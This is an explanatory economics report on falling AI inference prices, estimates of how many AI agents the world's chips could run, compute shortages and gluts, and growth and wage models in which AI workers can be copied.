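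Gundlach and colleagues' data support both Ord and Epoch AI, because they describe different customers. The cost of running the best available model on a given benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per answer, but the share was much smaller in mathematics and programming. A research laboratory that always wants the strongest model will keep paying more, as Ord expects. A company that needs an agent to process refunds can wait for the price to fall, and Epoch AI's reply is convincing for that kind of work.

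The reply includes one caution that applies even to refunds. Developers achieve some of the savings through distillation, and Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle, meaning they fail more readily on unfamiliar problems. They also do disproportionately well on benchmarks. The price of dependable work may therefore be falling more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

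### DeepSeek V4 and the companies that host it

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a useful test of how low prices can go, because its developer doesn't control who sells it. In early October, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 22 companies offering the August version, and a week later *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 19 offering the April version. The table compares DeepSeek's own August list prices with those of some of the companies that charge least for input tokens. The last column assumes eight input tokens for every output token, the mix SemiAnalysis used when it measured a running cost of 30 cents per million tokens.

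| Seller | Version | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Average, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | April | 0.171 | 0.341 | 0.19 |
| StreamLake | April | 0.209 | 0.418 | 0.23 |
| Ionstream | August | 0.149 | 1.48 | 0.30 |
| Relace | August | 0.11 | 2.70 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 0.435 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Wafer | August | 0.12 | 4.20 | 0.57 |

Some of the averages are above the measured cost and some are below it, as expected when sellers of the same model compete. Baidu's price is well below that cost. Baidu may have cheaper chips, use its chips more efficiently or be selling at a deliberate loss. The products also differ somewhat, since hosts run the model at different speeds and some store its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory.

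Prices this close to running cost move with the supply of chips. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026) tracks the models' prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. V4 Pro's input price there fell from $0.88 to $0.61 per million tokens on 1 December 2026 and rose from $0.59 to $0.89 on 4 December. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) reported in July that DeepSeek planned to double its prices at peak hours, as some electricity suppliers do, but DeepSeek's August price list did not include a peak rate. Peak pricing makes sense for a host because an extra request is costly only when all the host's chips are in use.

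Open-weight models also have a smaller share of the industry's revenue than of its use because they are cheaper. In a hypothetical market where they handled 30% of all tokens at a sixth of the average price of closed models, they would collect about 7% of the revenue. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered most of the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models held most of the highest scores, for which customers pay the most.

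### Who pays for training

Other hosts do not have to pay DeepSeek for training the model, so DeepSeek can recover that money only from its own sales. It earns about 18 cents per million tokens if its running cost matches SemiAnalysis' figure. At that margin, it would have to sell about 2.7 quadrillion tokens to recover a hypothetical development cost of $500 million. It would take 190,000 agents running day and night for a year to use that many tokens, and their operators could move any of them to a cheaper host.

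Somebody therefore has to pay for other reasons. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that financed its early work. Alibaba has its cloud business, while MiniMax and Z.ai have sold shares to investors who hope for profits later. A government might pay to avoid depending on foreign models. The funder also has to accept that nobody can recall released weights.

Customers of the leading companies also pay for some of it, through distillation. To distil a model, a developer gives a stronger model (the teacher) a large set of problems, collects its answers and often its reasoning, and trains a cheaper model (the student) to produce similar text. The teacher's developer paid for many failed attempts before its model learned to solve the problems. The student trains on finished solutions, so its developer avoids much of that cost. A million solutions of 10,000 tokens each would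 cost $100,000 at a price of $10 per million tokens. The student still needs a capable base model, and it may inherit the brittleness that Epoch AI describes.

### How many developers can survive

High fixed costs usually favour a few large producers, because a company with more customers can spread its development costs across them and charge less than smaller rivals. Spending on frontier models is still rising fast, so by this argument the industry should shrink to two or three developers.

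Catching up is much cheaper than leading, however. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the training computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, though relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a mean of about 60-fold but a median of only 16-fold. It leaves out closed models whose training computation outsiders cannot estimate well, and its author accepts that including a model such as o1 could make the fall less steep. According to a summary of his *New York Times* essay in *70% drop in AI costs* (ergophobe, 2026), the economist Jason Furman had expected AI to entrench the large technology companies but now thinks that intense competition is doing the opposite.

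Lower training costs do not guarantee a follower a profit, because the price it can charge falls too. Suppose a leader spends $5 billion on training and a follower reaches the same level of performance a year later for $500 million, a tenth as much. At Roodman's average rate, the price of that performance has fallen to a thirteenth of what it was. If both companies keep the same share of the price after running costs, the follower has to sell 1.3 times as many tasks as the leader to recover its training cost. If training has become only five times cheaper, the follower has to sell 2.6 times as many tasks as the leader.

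Followers also compete with the leaders' own cheap models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models are less of a threat than they look, because frontier developers are cutting the cost of older levels of performance as well as reaching new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap model in Roodman's example, is a closed OpenAI model, so a customer who would have moved to an open-weight model to save money may find that OpenAI already sells a model that is just as cheap.

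High fixed costs seem likely to keep the number of companies at the frontier small without giving them much lasting power over prices. With open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind, a leader can charge a premium for its newest abilities but has to sell last year's at close to what they cost to run. That is a weak basis for the spending commitments the leaders have made. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) treats cheaper tokens as a threat to the investment case for AI. The leaders' best hope is that lower prices bring in enough new work to raise total revenue. If the price of a task falls 13-fold in a year, revenue rises only if customers buy more than 13 times as many tasks and there are enough chips to run them.

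## How many workers the world's AI chips could run

The AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the best models of autumn 2026, or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to an Epoch AI study. Li and Bye (2026) summarise the study in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* and also ask whether there will be enough paid work for that many agents.

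### From memory to agents

Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, very fast memory that sits beside the processor, and the supply of this memory limits how many chips the industry can make. Li and Bye therefore start from projected memory shipments and calculate how many of NVIDIA's GB300 chips that memory could equip. A GB300 carries about 288 gigabytes, so shipments of ten billion gigabytes (a round number for illustration) would be enough for about 35 million chips.

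The total number of agents is the number of chips multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Li and Bye count each continuously running session of a model as one agent. In the illustration, one agent per chip gives 35 million agents, five give 175 million, and 55 give 1.9 billion. The total depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports results for five models. The lowest is 30 to 60 million agents on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the highest is 1.9 billion on V4 Pro.

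The number of agents per chip also depends on how long a record each agent has to keep. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the effect for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and all the sessions on a 72-chip rack can share them. Each session also needs its own cache of what it has already read. The cache for a record of 8,000 tokens takes up about 280 megabytes, so the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. The chips have to read both the weights and the session's cache from memory to write each new token, so long records also slow the work down.

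Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to match test results, then applied it to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. The last two columns of the table show its results divided by 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI thinks is roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all chips | Sessions at once | Sessions per chip |
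|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

With the same model and chips, the number of agents varies 40-fold depending on how much they have to read. Short chatbot questions fall near the top of the table, while long programming sessions can reach the bottom row or go beyond it.

### Hours and output

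Li and Bye convert agents into employees by counting hours. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops supplies the hours of 168/40 = 4.2 employees:

33 million × 4.2 ≈ 140 million full-time equivalents

171 million × 4.2 ≈ 720 million full-time equivalents

The 1.9 billion agents on V4 Pro would work as many hours as 8 billion employees, about one for every person alive. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. The 8 billion figure holds only if each agent has work all night and all weekend, which gives it 4.2 times an employee's hours. An agent that works only while a person is at a desk to direct it works the same hours as one employee.

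An hour of an agent's work can produce more or less than an hour of a person's. An agent that takes ten minutes to draft a report that would take a person five hours does 30 hours of human work in an hour. If two out of three of its reports are unusable, that falls to 10 hours. An agent that spends the hour waiting for a slow test to finish has no speed advantage. The conversion also counts a session of V4 Pro the same as a session of Claude Fable 5, although Fable 5 can finish tasks that V4 Pro fails. The figure of 8 billion is best read as a measure of how little computing power V4 Pro needs to run.

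At the ten minutes of review per agent-hour assumed earlier, checking the work of 720 million full-time equivalents would also take 120 million full-time reviewers, more than all the knowledge workers in the United States.

### Earlier estimates

Earlier estimates started from the hardware used to train a model. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argued that whoever built the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each with the computing power used to train it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later applied the same idea to GPT-4.

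The approximations used earlier for training budgets, 6nd operations to train a model with n weights on d tokens and 2n to process each token afterwards, show how this works. If training lasts D seconds, the chips perform 6nd/D operations a second. Once training is over, they can process

(6nd/D) ÷ 2n = 3d/D tokens per second

The number of copies that a model's training chips could run does not depend on the model's size, because a larger model takes more compute to run but also needed proportionately more chips to train. Davidson's figures for GPT-4 imply about 10 trillion training tokens and 115 days of training, or roughly 10 million seconds. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so the same chips could generate about 3 million tokens a second. That is enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

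The method assumes that chips do as much useful arithmetic when running a model as when training it. But chips often wait for data from memory while generating text, so the actual number of workers would be lower. The method also counts only one developer's training chips, although a successful model would probably run on many more.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. Dean expected the world's AI chips to have the computing power of 100 million NVIDIA H100s by the end of 2027, with the leading company using 15% to 20% of it. With 6% of its share, that company could run about a million copies of its model, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

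| Estimate | Hardware | Model | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | The chips that trained the model | A future human-level AI | Several hundred million, for a year |
| Davidson, 2023 | The chips that trained the model | GPT-4 | 300,000 |
| Dean, 2025 | 6% of one company's chips | A future superintelligent AI | 1 million, at 50 times human speed |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | All AI chips shipped in 2025–2027 | The best models of autumn 2026 | 33 to 171 million |

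Dean's figure of one million is lower than the other forecasts, but it uses only about 1% of the world's chips. Those chips could run 50 million workers at human speed, and all the world's chips could run 5 billion. Dean assumed large efficiency gains and specialized inference chips. Li and Bye assume neither and count models that already exist, which makes their estimate the most useful of the four for the next two years.

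Estimates for chips already in use are much lower. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a personal blog post from March 2026, estimated that these chips could run 6.8 million digital employees working 40 hours a week.

### What limits the number

The supply of memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit, limited AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor dies. Factories could have made more processors for AI, but designers would have had no memory to put beside them. According to Epoch AI, memory's share of these companies' spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

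Agents make the shortage of memory worse because they keep rereading long records. Downing's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Agents also need ordinary processors to run browsers and other programs. CFi.CN's *AI智能体引爆CPU存储需求 2027年加速器出货量大幅上调* (2026), a Chinese report, cites analysts who think data centres may go from one ordinary processor for every eight AI chips to one for every two. The analysts expect manufacturers to ship 34.5 million AI chips in 2027, 19% more than in their previous forecast. That total includes many chips less powerful than a GB300.

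The finished chips need buildings and electricity. In January 2026, The Decoder reported Epoch AI's count of AI chips, which were equivalent to 15 million H100s and needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City. Dean's forecast of 18 million for the end of 2025 was fairly close. Dean also forecast that AI data centres would need about 60 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Li and Bye warn that slow construction could delay the use of shipped chips, so some of the agents in their estimate may not run until 2028 or later.

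Much of the hardware will be used for other purposes. Developers need chips to train the next model and run experiments. Dean estimated that Google and Meta used around 30% of theirs to develop advanced AI and most of the rest to recommend videos, posts and advertisements. Epoch AI also finds that the leading laboratories do not use a large part of the world's AI computing. If only 20% of the chips ran agents for customers, the range of 33 to 171 million would fall to 7 to 34 million, or about 28 to 144 million full-time equivalents.

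Capacity is nevertheless growing fast. The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*), down from roughly sixfold in 2023 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

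These figures measure only arithmetic, but running an agent also depends on memory and the links between chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduces an index that accounts for all three. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for running agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. New chips are evidently improving faster at running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests.

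### What an instance costs when chips are scarce

Suppose a chip uses 20 cents' worth of electricity an hour and can run two agents. If the chip would otherwise stand idle, each agent costs 10 cents an hour to run. If another customer would pay $6 for the same hour, each agent costs $3, because running the two agents means giving up the $6. This opportunity cost applies even to a developer that has already paid for its chips.

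If R is the most that a chip could earn elsewhere in an hour and k is the number of agents it can run, then

cost of an agent-hour = R/k

Copying the weights changes neither k nor R. Better software or a smaller model raises k and makes each agent cheaper, as falling prices have shown. A shortage raises R, so an agent-hour can become more expensive even when the model, the chip and the electricity stay the same.

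The best alternative use of a chip may be the developer's own research. If a developer expects an hour of training on the chip to add $8 to its next model's earnings, it should turn down a customer who offers $6 for that hour. Developers therefore have a reason to limit sales of a popular model even when every sale would more than cover the cost of running it.

Scarcity also determines which jobs agents do. If computing costs $3 an hour, it is worth running an agent for an hour of programming that saves an employer $30, but not for an hour of sorting old documents that is worth only $1. Epoch AI also expects that in a shortage, the largest models would go to work such as programming, while everyday users would move to smaller ones.

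### Shortage

In May 2026, Epoch AI thought a shortage of AI computing capacity had begun or was near. The number of tokens the industry processed was growing about 10-fold a year, while the number the world's chips could produce with a given model was growing only 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples each year.

Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI. Epoch AI also estimated that if all the world's programmers who use AI daily used it that heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply 6 billion tokens a second with records of 25,000 tokens, but only 500 million with records of 128,000. A shortage could therefore affect long agent sessions while short questions remained cheap.

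The 10-fold yearly growth in tokens probably overstates the need for chips. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents now dominate inference traffic, and in its set of agent sessions, more than 95% of the input comes from caches. Cached text needs little new computation, although it still takes up memory. Epoch AI also did not know how much of the growth came from small models. Even so, tokens growing 10-fold a year would outpace capacity for agents, which grows 4.6-fold, by a factor of about two each year.

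Prices and rationing are more direct evidence that customers have wanted more agent-hours than the available chips could supply. Chip rents have risen steeply since 2024, and Anthropic has lowered customers' usage limits at busy hours and encouraged them to work at quieter ones.

### Glut

Li and Bye also consider whether their main estimate could be too high by calculating the revenue it implies. They assume that 20% of the computing serves paying customers at current API prices, the rates companies pay to use a model from their own software. That would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

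The revenue estimate and the estimate of 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5 each span about a factor of two. With that model, 20% of the chips would run 6 to 12 million agents, each bringing in about $440,000 a year, or $50 an hour around the clock. Many customers would pay that for difficult programming, but they seem much less likely to pay it for millions of agents doing routine office work.

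A reader of the article, Duane McMullen, objected that API prices have been halving every quarter. But lower prices don't necessarily reduce revenue per chip. If better software halves the price of an agent-hour by letting each chip run twice as many agents, the chip earns as much as before, as long as customers buy the extra hours. Revenue per chip falls when sellers accept thinner margins or cannot find enough buyers.

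The gap between $1 trillion and Li and Bye's figures is also weaker evidence of a future glut than it looks, because a large gap already existed in October 2026, when chips were scarce. If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, the chips available then were about a seventh of those expected at the end of 2027, and the same assumptions imply revenue of roughly $390 billion to $790 billion a year. Stewart puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at that time at $105 billion, and the six leading Chinese companies add only about a tenth of that. The most likely explanation for the gap is that fewer than 20% of the chips serve paying customers at full API prices, or that those chips are not busy all the time.

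Whether a glut develops depends more on how fast revenue and capacity grow. If revenue grows fivefold a year and capacity 4.6-fold, revenue per unit of capacity rises by about 9% a year. If revenue grows only threefold, revenue per unit falls by about a third a year. Production cannot adjust quickly, because factories make the processor dies about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, and data centres take even longer to build. The industry could therefore go from a shortage to a glut even if no one cancels an order.

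In a glut, the owner of an idle chip would accept any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep. The price of an agent-hour in the example would fall from $3 towards 10 cents, and it would become worth paying an agent to sort the old documents. Customers would gain at the expense of chip owners and of developers such as Anthropic, which have committed years in advance to paying for computing.

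## Growth models in which workers can be copied

What millions of extra agents would do to economic growth depends on a distinction that Paul Romer put at the centre of growth theory in 1990. If a country builds a second copy of every factory and hires as many workers again, its output doubles. It does not need a second set of designs, because designs are nonrival and both sets of factories can use the same ones. If the country improves the designs as well, output more than doubles. In symbols,

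Y = A × F(K, L)

where Y is output, A the stock of ideas, K capital such as machines and buildings, and L labour. Doubling K and L doubles Y, and doubling A too multiplies Y by four. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Increasing returns would make growth accelerate if a country could reinvest its output in every input. A country can buy more machines and pay for more research, but it cannot manufacture workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI able to replace people in most jobs would change this, because more chips would then mean more labour. They find that standard growth models would then generally predict "explosive" growth, defined as world output rising at least 30% in a year. By comparison, American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones (2026) in *AI and Our Economic Future*.

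### Chips that build chips

Erdil and Besiroglu described a further source of increasing returns in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. It comes from combining copying with the training–inference trade-off, c, which measures how far extra training reduces the computation needed at each use. Let T be the computation spent on training a model and I the computation spent on running it. With a given model, twice as much inference runs twice as many copies and produces twice as much output:

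f(T, I) = g(T) × I

The trade-off adds a second condition. Dividing training by any number x and multiplying inference by x^c leaves output unchanged:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

Setting x equal to T turns the right-hand side into f(1, I × T^c), which equals g(1) × I × T^c by the first equation. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c.

A developer with twice as many chips can double both T and I, which multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Output rises fourfold if c is 1, and 2.8-fold if c is 0.5, Toby Ord's lower figure. An economy of human workers gets increasing returns only from new ideas, whereas an economy of AI workers can also get them from training. The calculation leaves out prices, which would fall if customers did not want four times as much of the same work.

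The effect is strongest if AI can make chips. In Epoch AI's simplest example, the economy consists of a stock of chips, K. A fraction q of them trains models and the rest build more chips:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

Suppose c is 1, q is 1/2, and K and T both start at 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dK/dT = T, so K = (T² + 1)/2. Substituting this into the second equation gives dT/dt = (T² + 1)/4, so T = tan(t/4 + π/4). T becomes infinite when t reaches π.

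| Time, t | Training, T | Chips, K | Growth rate of K per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 84% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 170% |
| 3 | 28 | 399 | 1,400% |
| 3.1 | 96 | 4,625 | 4,800% |

If t is measured in years, the stock of chips becomes infinite a little over three years after the start. If c were zero, extra training would achieve nothing, and there would be 4.5 chips at t = 3 instead of 399. If c were 0.5, the stock would still become infinite, but at about t = 5.4.

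A real stock of chips can't become infinite, so some of the assumptions must be false. In this economy chips never wear out, all output goes into making more of them, and nothing else is scarce. T also adds up all the training ever done, as if no model ever became obsolete.

Epoch AI expects the trade-off between training and inference compute to fail in two ways. First, it usually holds over only a few factors of ten, beyond which more inference cannot make up for less training. This limit alone does not remove increasing returns, because doubling both kinds of compute leaves their ratio unchanged. The second, more serious limit is that every product needs a minimum amount of computation. A chip needs at least about one arithmetic operation to produce an original token, so beyond some point further training stops making a model more efficient. Increasing returns therefore last for only a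 limited number of doublings.

Suppose training stops helping once T reaches 10, which happens at about t = 2.7. If the economy then uses all its chips to build more, the stock grows exponentially at 20 times its original rate. The limit rules out infinite output, but growth is still extremely fast. The growth rate depends on how far training can go, which may itself be limited. *GATE* (2025), a larger simulation model from Epoch AI, cites work finding that delays in moving data could severely restrict training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations.

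### A ceiling on wages

Fast growth does not guarantee rising wages. Suppose an employer can rent an instance for r dollars an hour, and the instance does the work of a people. An hour of one person's work then costs r/a when AI does it, plus some amount h for checking. If the employer sees no difference between the two, the most it will pay a person is

highest wage = r/a + h

In the earlier invented example, the instance costs $5 an hour and review costs $5, so the ceiling on the wage is $10, a third of the person's $30. But that review cost assumed that reviewers also earned $30 an hour. If they come from the same pool of workers, their pay falls too. Ten minutes of review then costs a sixth of the hourly wage w, so w = $5 + w/6, which gives w = $6.

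The ceiling on pay applies to a whole occupation because the machine can be copied. A capable machine that nobody could copy would replace one worker and leave everyone else's pay roughly unchanged. Anyone with enough chips can run another instance of an open-weight model, so it competes for every job of the same kind at once.

The ceiling on wages depends on the price employers pay for an agent, not on what the model costs to run. At the $50 an hour implied by Li and Bye's revenue estimate, an agent costs more than most people earn. A chip shortage protects wages by raising the price of agents, while better software lowers that price. In Roodman's GPQA Diamond example, r/a fell 725-fold, but the cost of checking the answer may not have fallen.

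The economist Robin Hanson worked out much of this reasoning long before there were useful agents. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagined "uploads", computer simulations of particular human brains. Suppose an upload who works as a contract lawyer agrees to be copied whenever the copy can earn enough to pay for its hardware and a life worth living. She will keep making copies until contract lawyers' pay falls close to the lowest wage that she, or any other such lawyer, would accept. Just a few willing uploads can bring pay down for everyone, and copies of a single lawyer might end up doing much of the work.

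Hanson also thought copies might sell their labour well above marginal cost to recover the cost of training, as software companies do. He later told Gizmodo that wages would fall to the cost of hardware, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two able workers to compete for the job. The first two terms are the average cost formula, m + F/Q, applied to a worker.

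### Growth and wages in Hanson's model

In 1998 Hanson announced *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, his first formal model of the same question. The later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, explains why machines could raise wages for a long time and then lower them. At first, computers do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and they make people in other jobs more productive. As computers get cheaper they take over more jobs, until competition from them lowers wages more than the productivity gains raise them. Hanson's numerical example assumes that computer prices halve every two years, the population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1% a year.

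| Situation | Growth of output per year | Time for output to double | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before machines replace people | 4.3% | 16 years | Rise with output per person |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months | Halve about every two years |
| 5% of output pays for work only people can do | 31% | 27 months | Rise by about 30% a year after an initial fall |

The wage result in the last row depends heavily on a small amount of protected work, such as service that customers value because a human provides it. Labour's share of output falls from 25% to 5%, but at that growth rate wages pass their old level in less than six years. Without such work, people could not become richer by working, though they still could if they owned enough of the computers.

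Pascual Restrepo's account of the long run is less bleak for workers as a group. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that society develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do any useful work given enough computation. For each human skill, he takes the hardest task it can perform and measures how much computation a machine would need to do the same. He calls this amount the skill's compute-equivalent units, or CEU. If a unit of computation is worth A, wages converge to

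wage = A × CEU

This is the r/a ceiling without the cost of checking. People still earn a wage because their work frees scarce chips for other uses. Some jobs may stay entirely human because chips are more valuable in other uses, but these jobs pay less than A × CEU, since at a higher wage somebody would automate them.

As the supply of computation grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero, though this could take some time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, and about 10^21 for all the world's computers in 2023. Even at the low estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second, about 80,000 times as many as the computers. If computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would close that gap in nine or ten years, assuming a machine needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work.

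### When total wages can still rise

Restrepo also proves that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a small but representative group of workers moved to a place without AI and produced goods as they did before. Their output and wages would return to their old levels. If they had been earning less than that in the wider economy, the move would raise total output. But Restrepo assumes that competitive markets already arrange production in the best possible way, so the workers must have been earning at least their old wages before the move.

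The proof requires that people and computation are the only scarce inputs, and that doubling both doubles output. If the workers in the AI-free zone also need land, they have to compete for it with data centres and automated factories. Their wages could then fall. Restrepo shows that wages and income from land combined would still rise, but this helps workers only if they own some of the land.

Wages fall in Hanson's model but not in Restrepo's because the price of computation behaves differently in the two. Hanson assumes that computers keep getting cheaper and that the economy has diminishing returns, so r keeps falling, and the ceiling on wages falls with it. In Restrepo's model, each extra unit of computation adds the same amount of output however much computation there already is, so its value settles at A and wages settle too.

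Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses diminishing returns to argue that wages might fall below what a person needs to live on. Its starting point is a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Here a is an exponent, not the number of people an instance replaces. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is aY/L. If AI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000 and a + b is 1, the wage stays the same. If a + b is 0.9, because an input such as land does not grow with the rest, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.1), or about one half. Better technology (a larger A) would have to double output to offset this. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that full automation could raise or lower wages, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

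Some people can also lose a lot even when the total rises. Restrepo finds that if chips are the main constraint, employers automate each job gradually and wages move smoothly. If chips are plentiful and the constraint is knowing how to automate a job, employment in that job drops as soon as somebody works out how. People whose last remaining task becomes automatable lose the premium their scarce skill earned. Recent experience includes some of both, since chips have been scarce while new models have quickly made new kinds of work possible.

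### Tasks that resist automation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, gives the strongest reason to doubt explosive growth. In its model, tasks are complements, so doing much more of one adds little unless the others increase too. A building project with unlimited architectural drawings still needs bricklayers. As automated tasks become cheap, spending shifts towards the remaining tasks, which come to limit the whole economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

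The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0.5, output is given by a weighted harmonic mean:

output = 1 / (s/m + (1 − s)/n)

Here, s is the share of tasks that AI can do, m is the labour in each of those tasks and n is the labour in each of the others, with m and n measured as multiples of their levels before automation. The table assumes that AI can do 90% of tasks. In the second column, the people already doing the other 10% stay in those tasks, and those whose work AI takes over leave the labour force. In the third, everyone moves into the remaining tasks, so each has ten times as many people as before.

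| Labour in each automated task | Output if displaced workers leave work | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 5.3 times as much | 10 times as much |
| 100 times as much | 9.2 times as much | 53 times as much |
| Unlimited | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |

If displaced workers find no other work, raising the AI labour in each task from ten times the old level to infinity less than doubles output. *GATE* lets users assume either that displaced workers find no other work or that they all move to new work without difficulty, which is the default. Workers need time to retrain and search for jobs, so the true result probably lies between the two columns.

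Past experience supports Aghion and colleagues, who point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War without any visible acceleration of economic growth. Jones similarly notes that a person with a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times as productive.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the bottlenecks have to be severe to rule out explosive growth. Even if people have to do 25% of tasks and σ is only one third, their formula gives an eightfold rise in output when displaced workers move into those tasks. If that rise took less than eight years, growth would average at least 30% a year. They think both numbers are pessimistic, and point to estimates of σ for the American economy that run from 0.45 to 0.87. But those estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour across the whole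 economy, which may be quite different from how easily one task replaces another. Their reply also assumes practically unlimited AI labour in the automated tasks, and there may not be enough chips to provide that for many years.

A second reply is that growth may look modest for years and then rise sharply, because if tasks are complements, automating the last few removes the constraint on everything else. Aghion and colleagues show that the sharp rise need not happen. If a constant fraction of the remaining tasks becomes automatable each year, the number left approaches zero but never reaches it. In their example, output then grows at a steady rate, and labour still earns about two thirds of income. Restrepo gets the opposite result because he assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every task with a finite amount of computation.

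Checking AI's work could be one of those last tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI remains unreliable and people have to supervise it, the effect on growth is the same as if AI could not do part of the work. If each agent-hour needs ten minutes of review, an hour of human review covers at most six agent-hours, however many chips there are. Cutting review to one minute raises the limit to sixty. As agents get cheaper, review also becomes most of the cost of a job, so employers have a growing reason to do less of it.

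### Land, energy and ideas

Even if AI could do every task, investment cannot increase every physical input. Erdil and Besiroglu let β measure how far output rises when all the inputs that investment can increase rise together. If doubling them doubles output, β is 1. More research adds to this, but less and less as ideas become harder to find. They use an estimate from American data that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32. Growth therefore accelerates if

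β + 0.32 > 1

or whenever β is above 0.68.

*GATE* includes a fixed input, such as land or natural resources, whose contribution to output has an exponent μ. When every other input doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^(1 − μ), so β is 1 − μ. By Erdil and Besiroglu's test, growth could still accelerate if μ was below 0.32. They think this condition is easy to meet on present evidence. But the formula keeps the importance of land fixed however scarce it becomes relative to other inputs. If land is a bottleneck, its share of income would rise as the economy grew, and the condition could fail later.

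They also estimate how much physical room is left for growth. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up areas occupy about 1.5% of habitable land. If there is room for output to expand a hundredfold, it could grow by 30% a year for about 17 years, even with no improvement in efficiency. The speed of expansion is a more immediate problem. China's output grew by about 10% a year over a long period and 15% at best, whereas explosive growth would require power stations, factories and mines to expand at about twice China's best rate. Computing capacity has already grown faster than this, though its growth also depends on building data centres.

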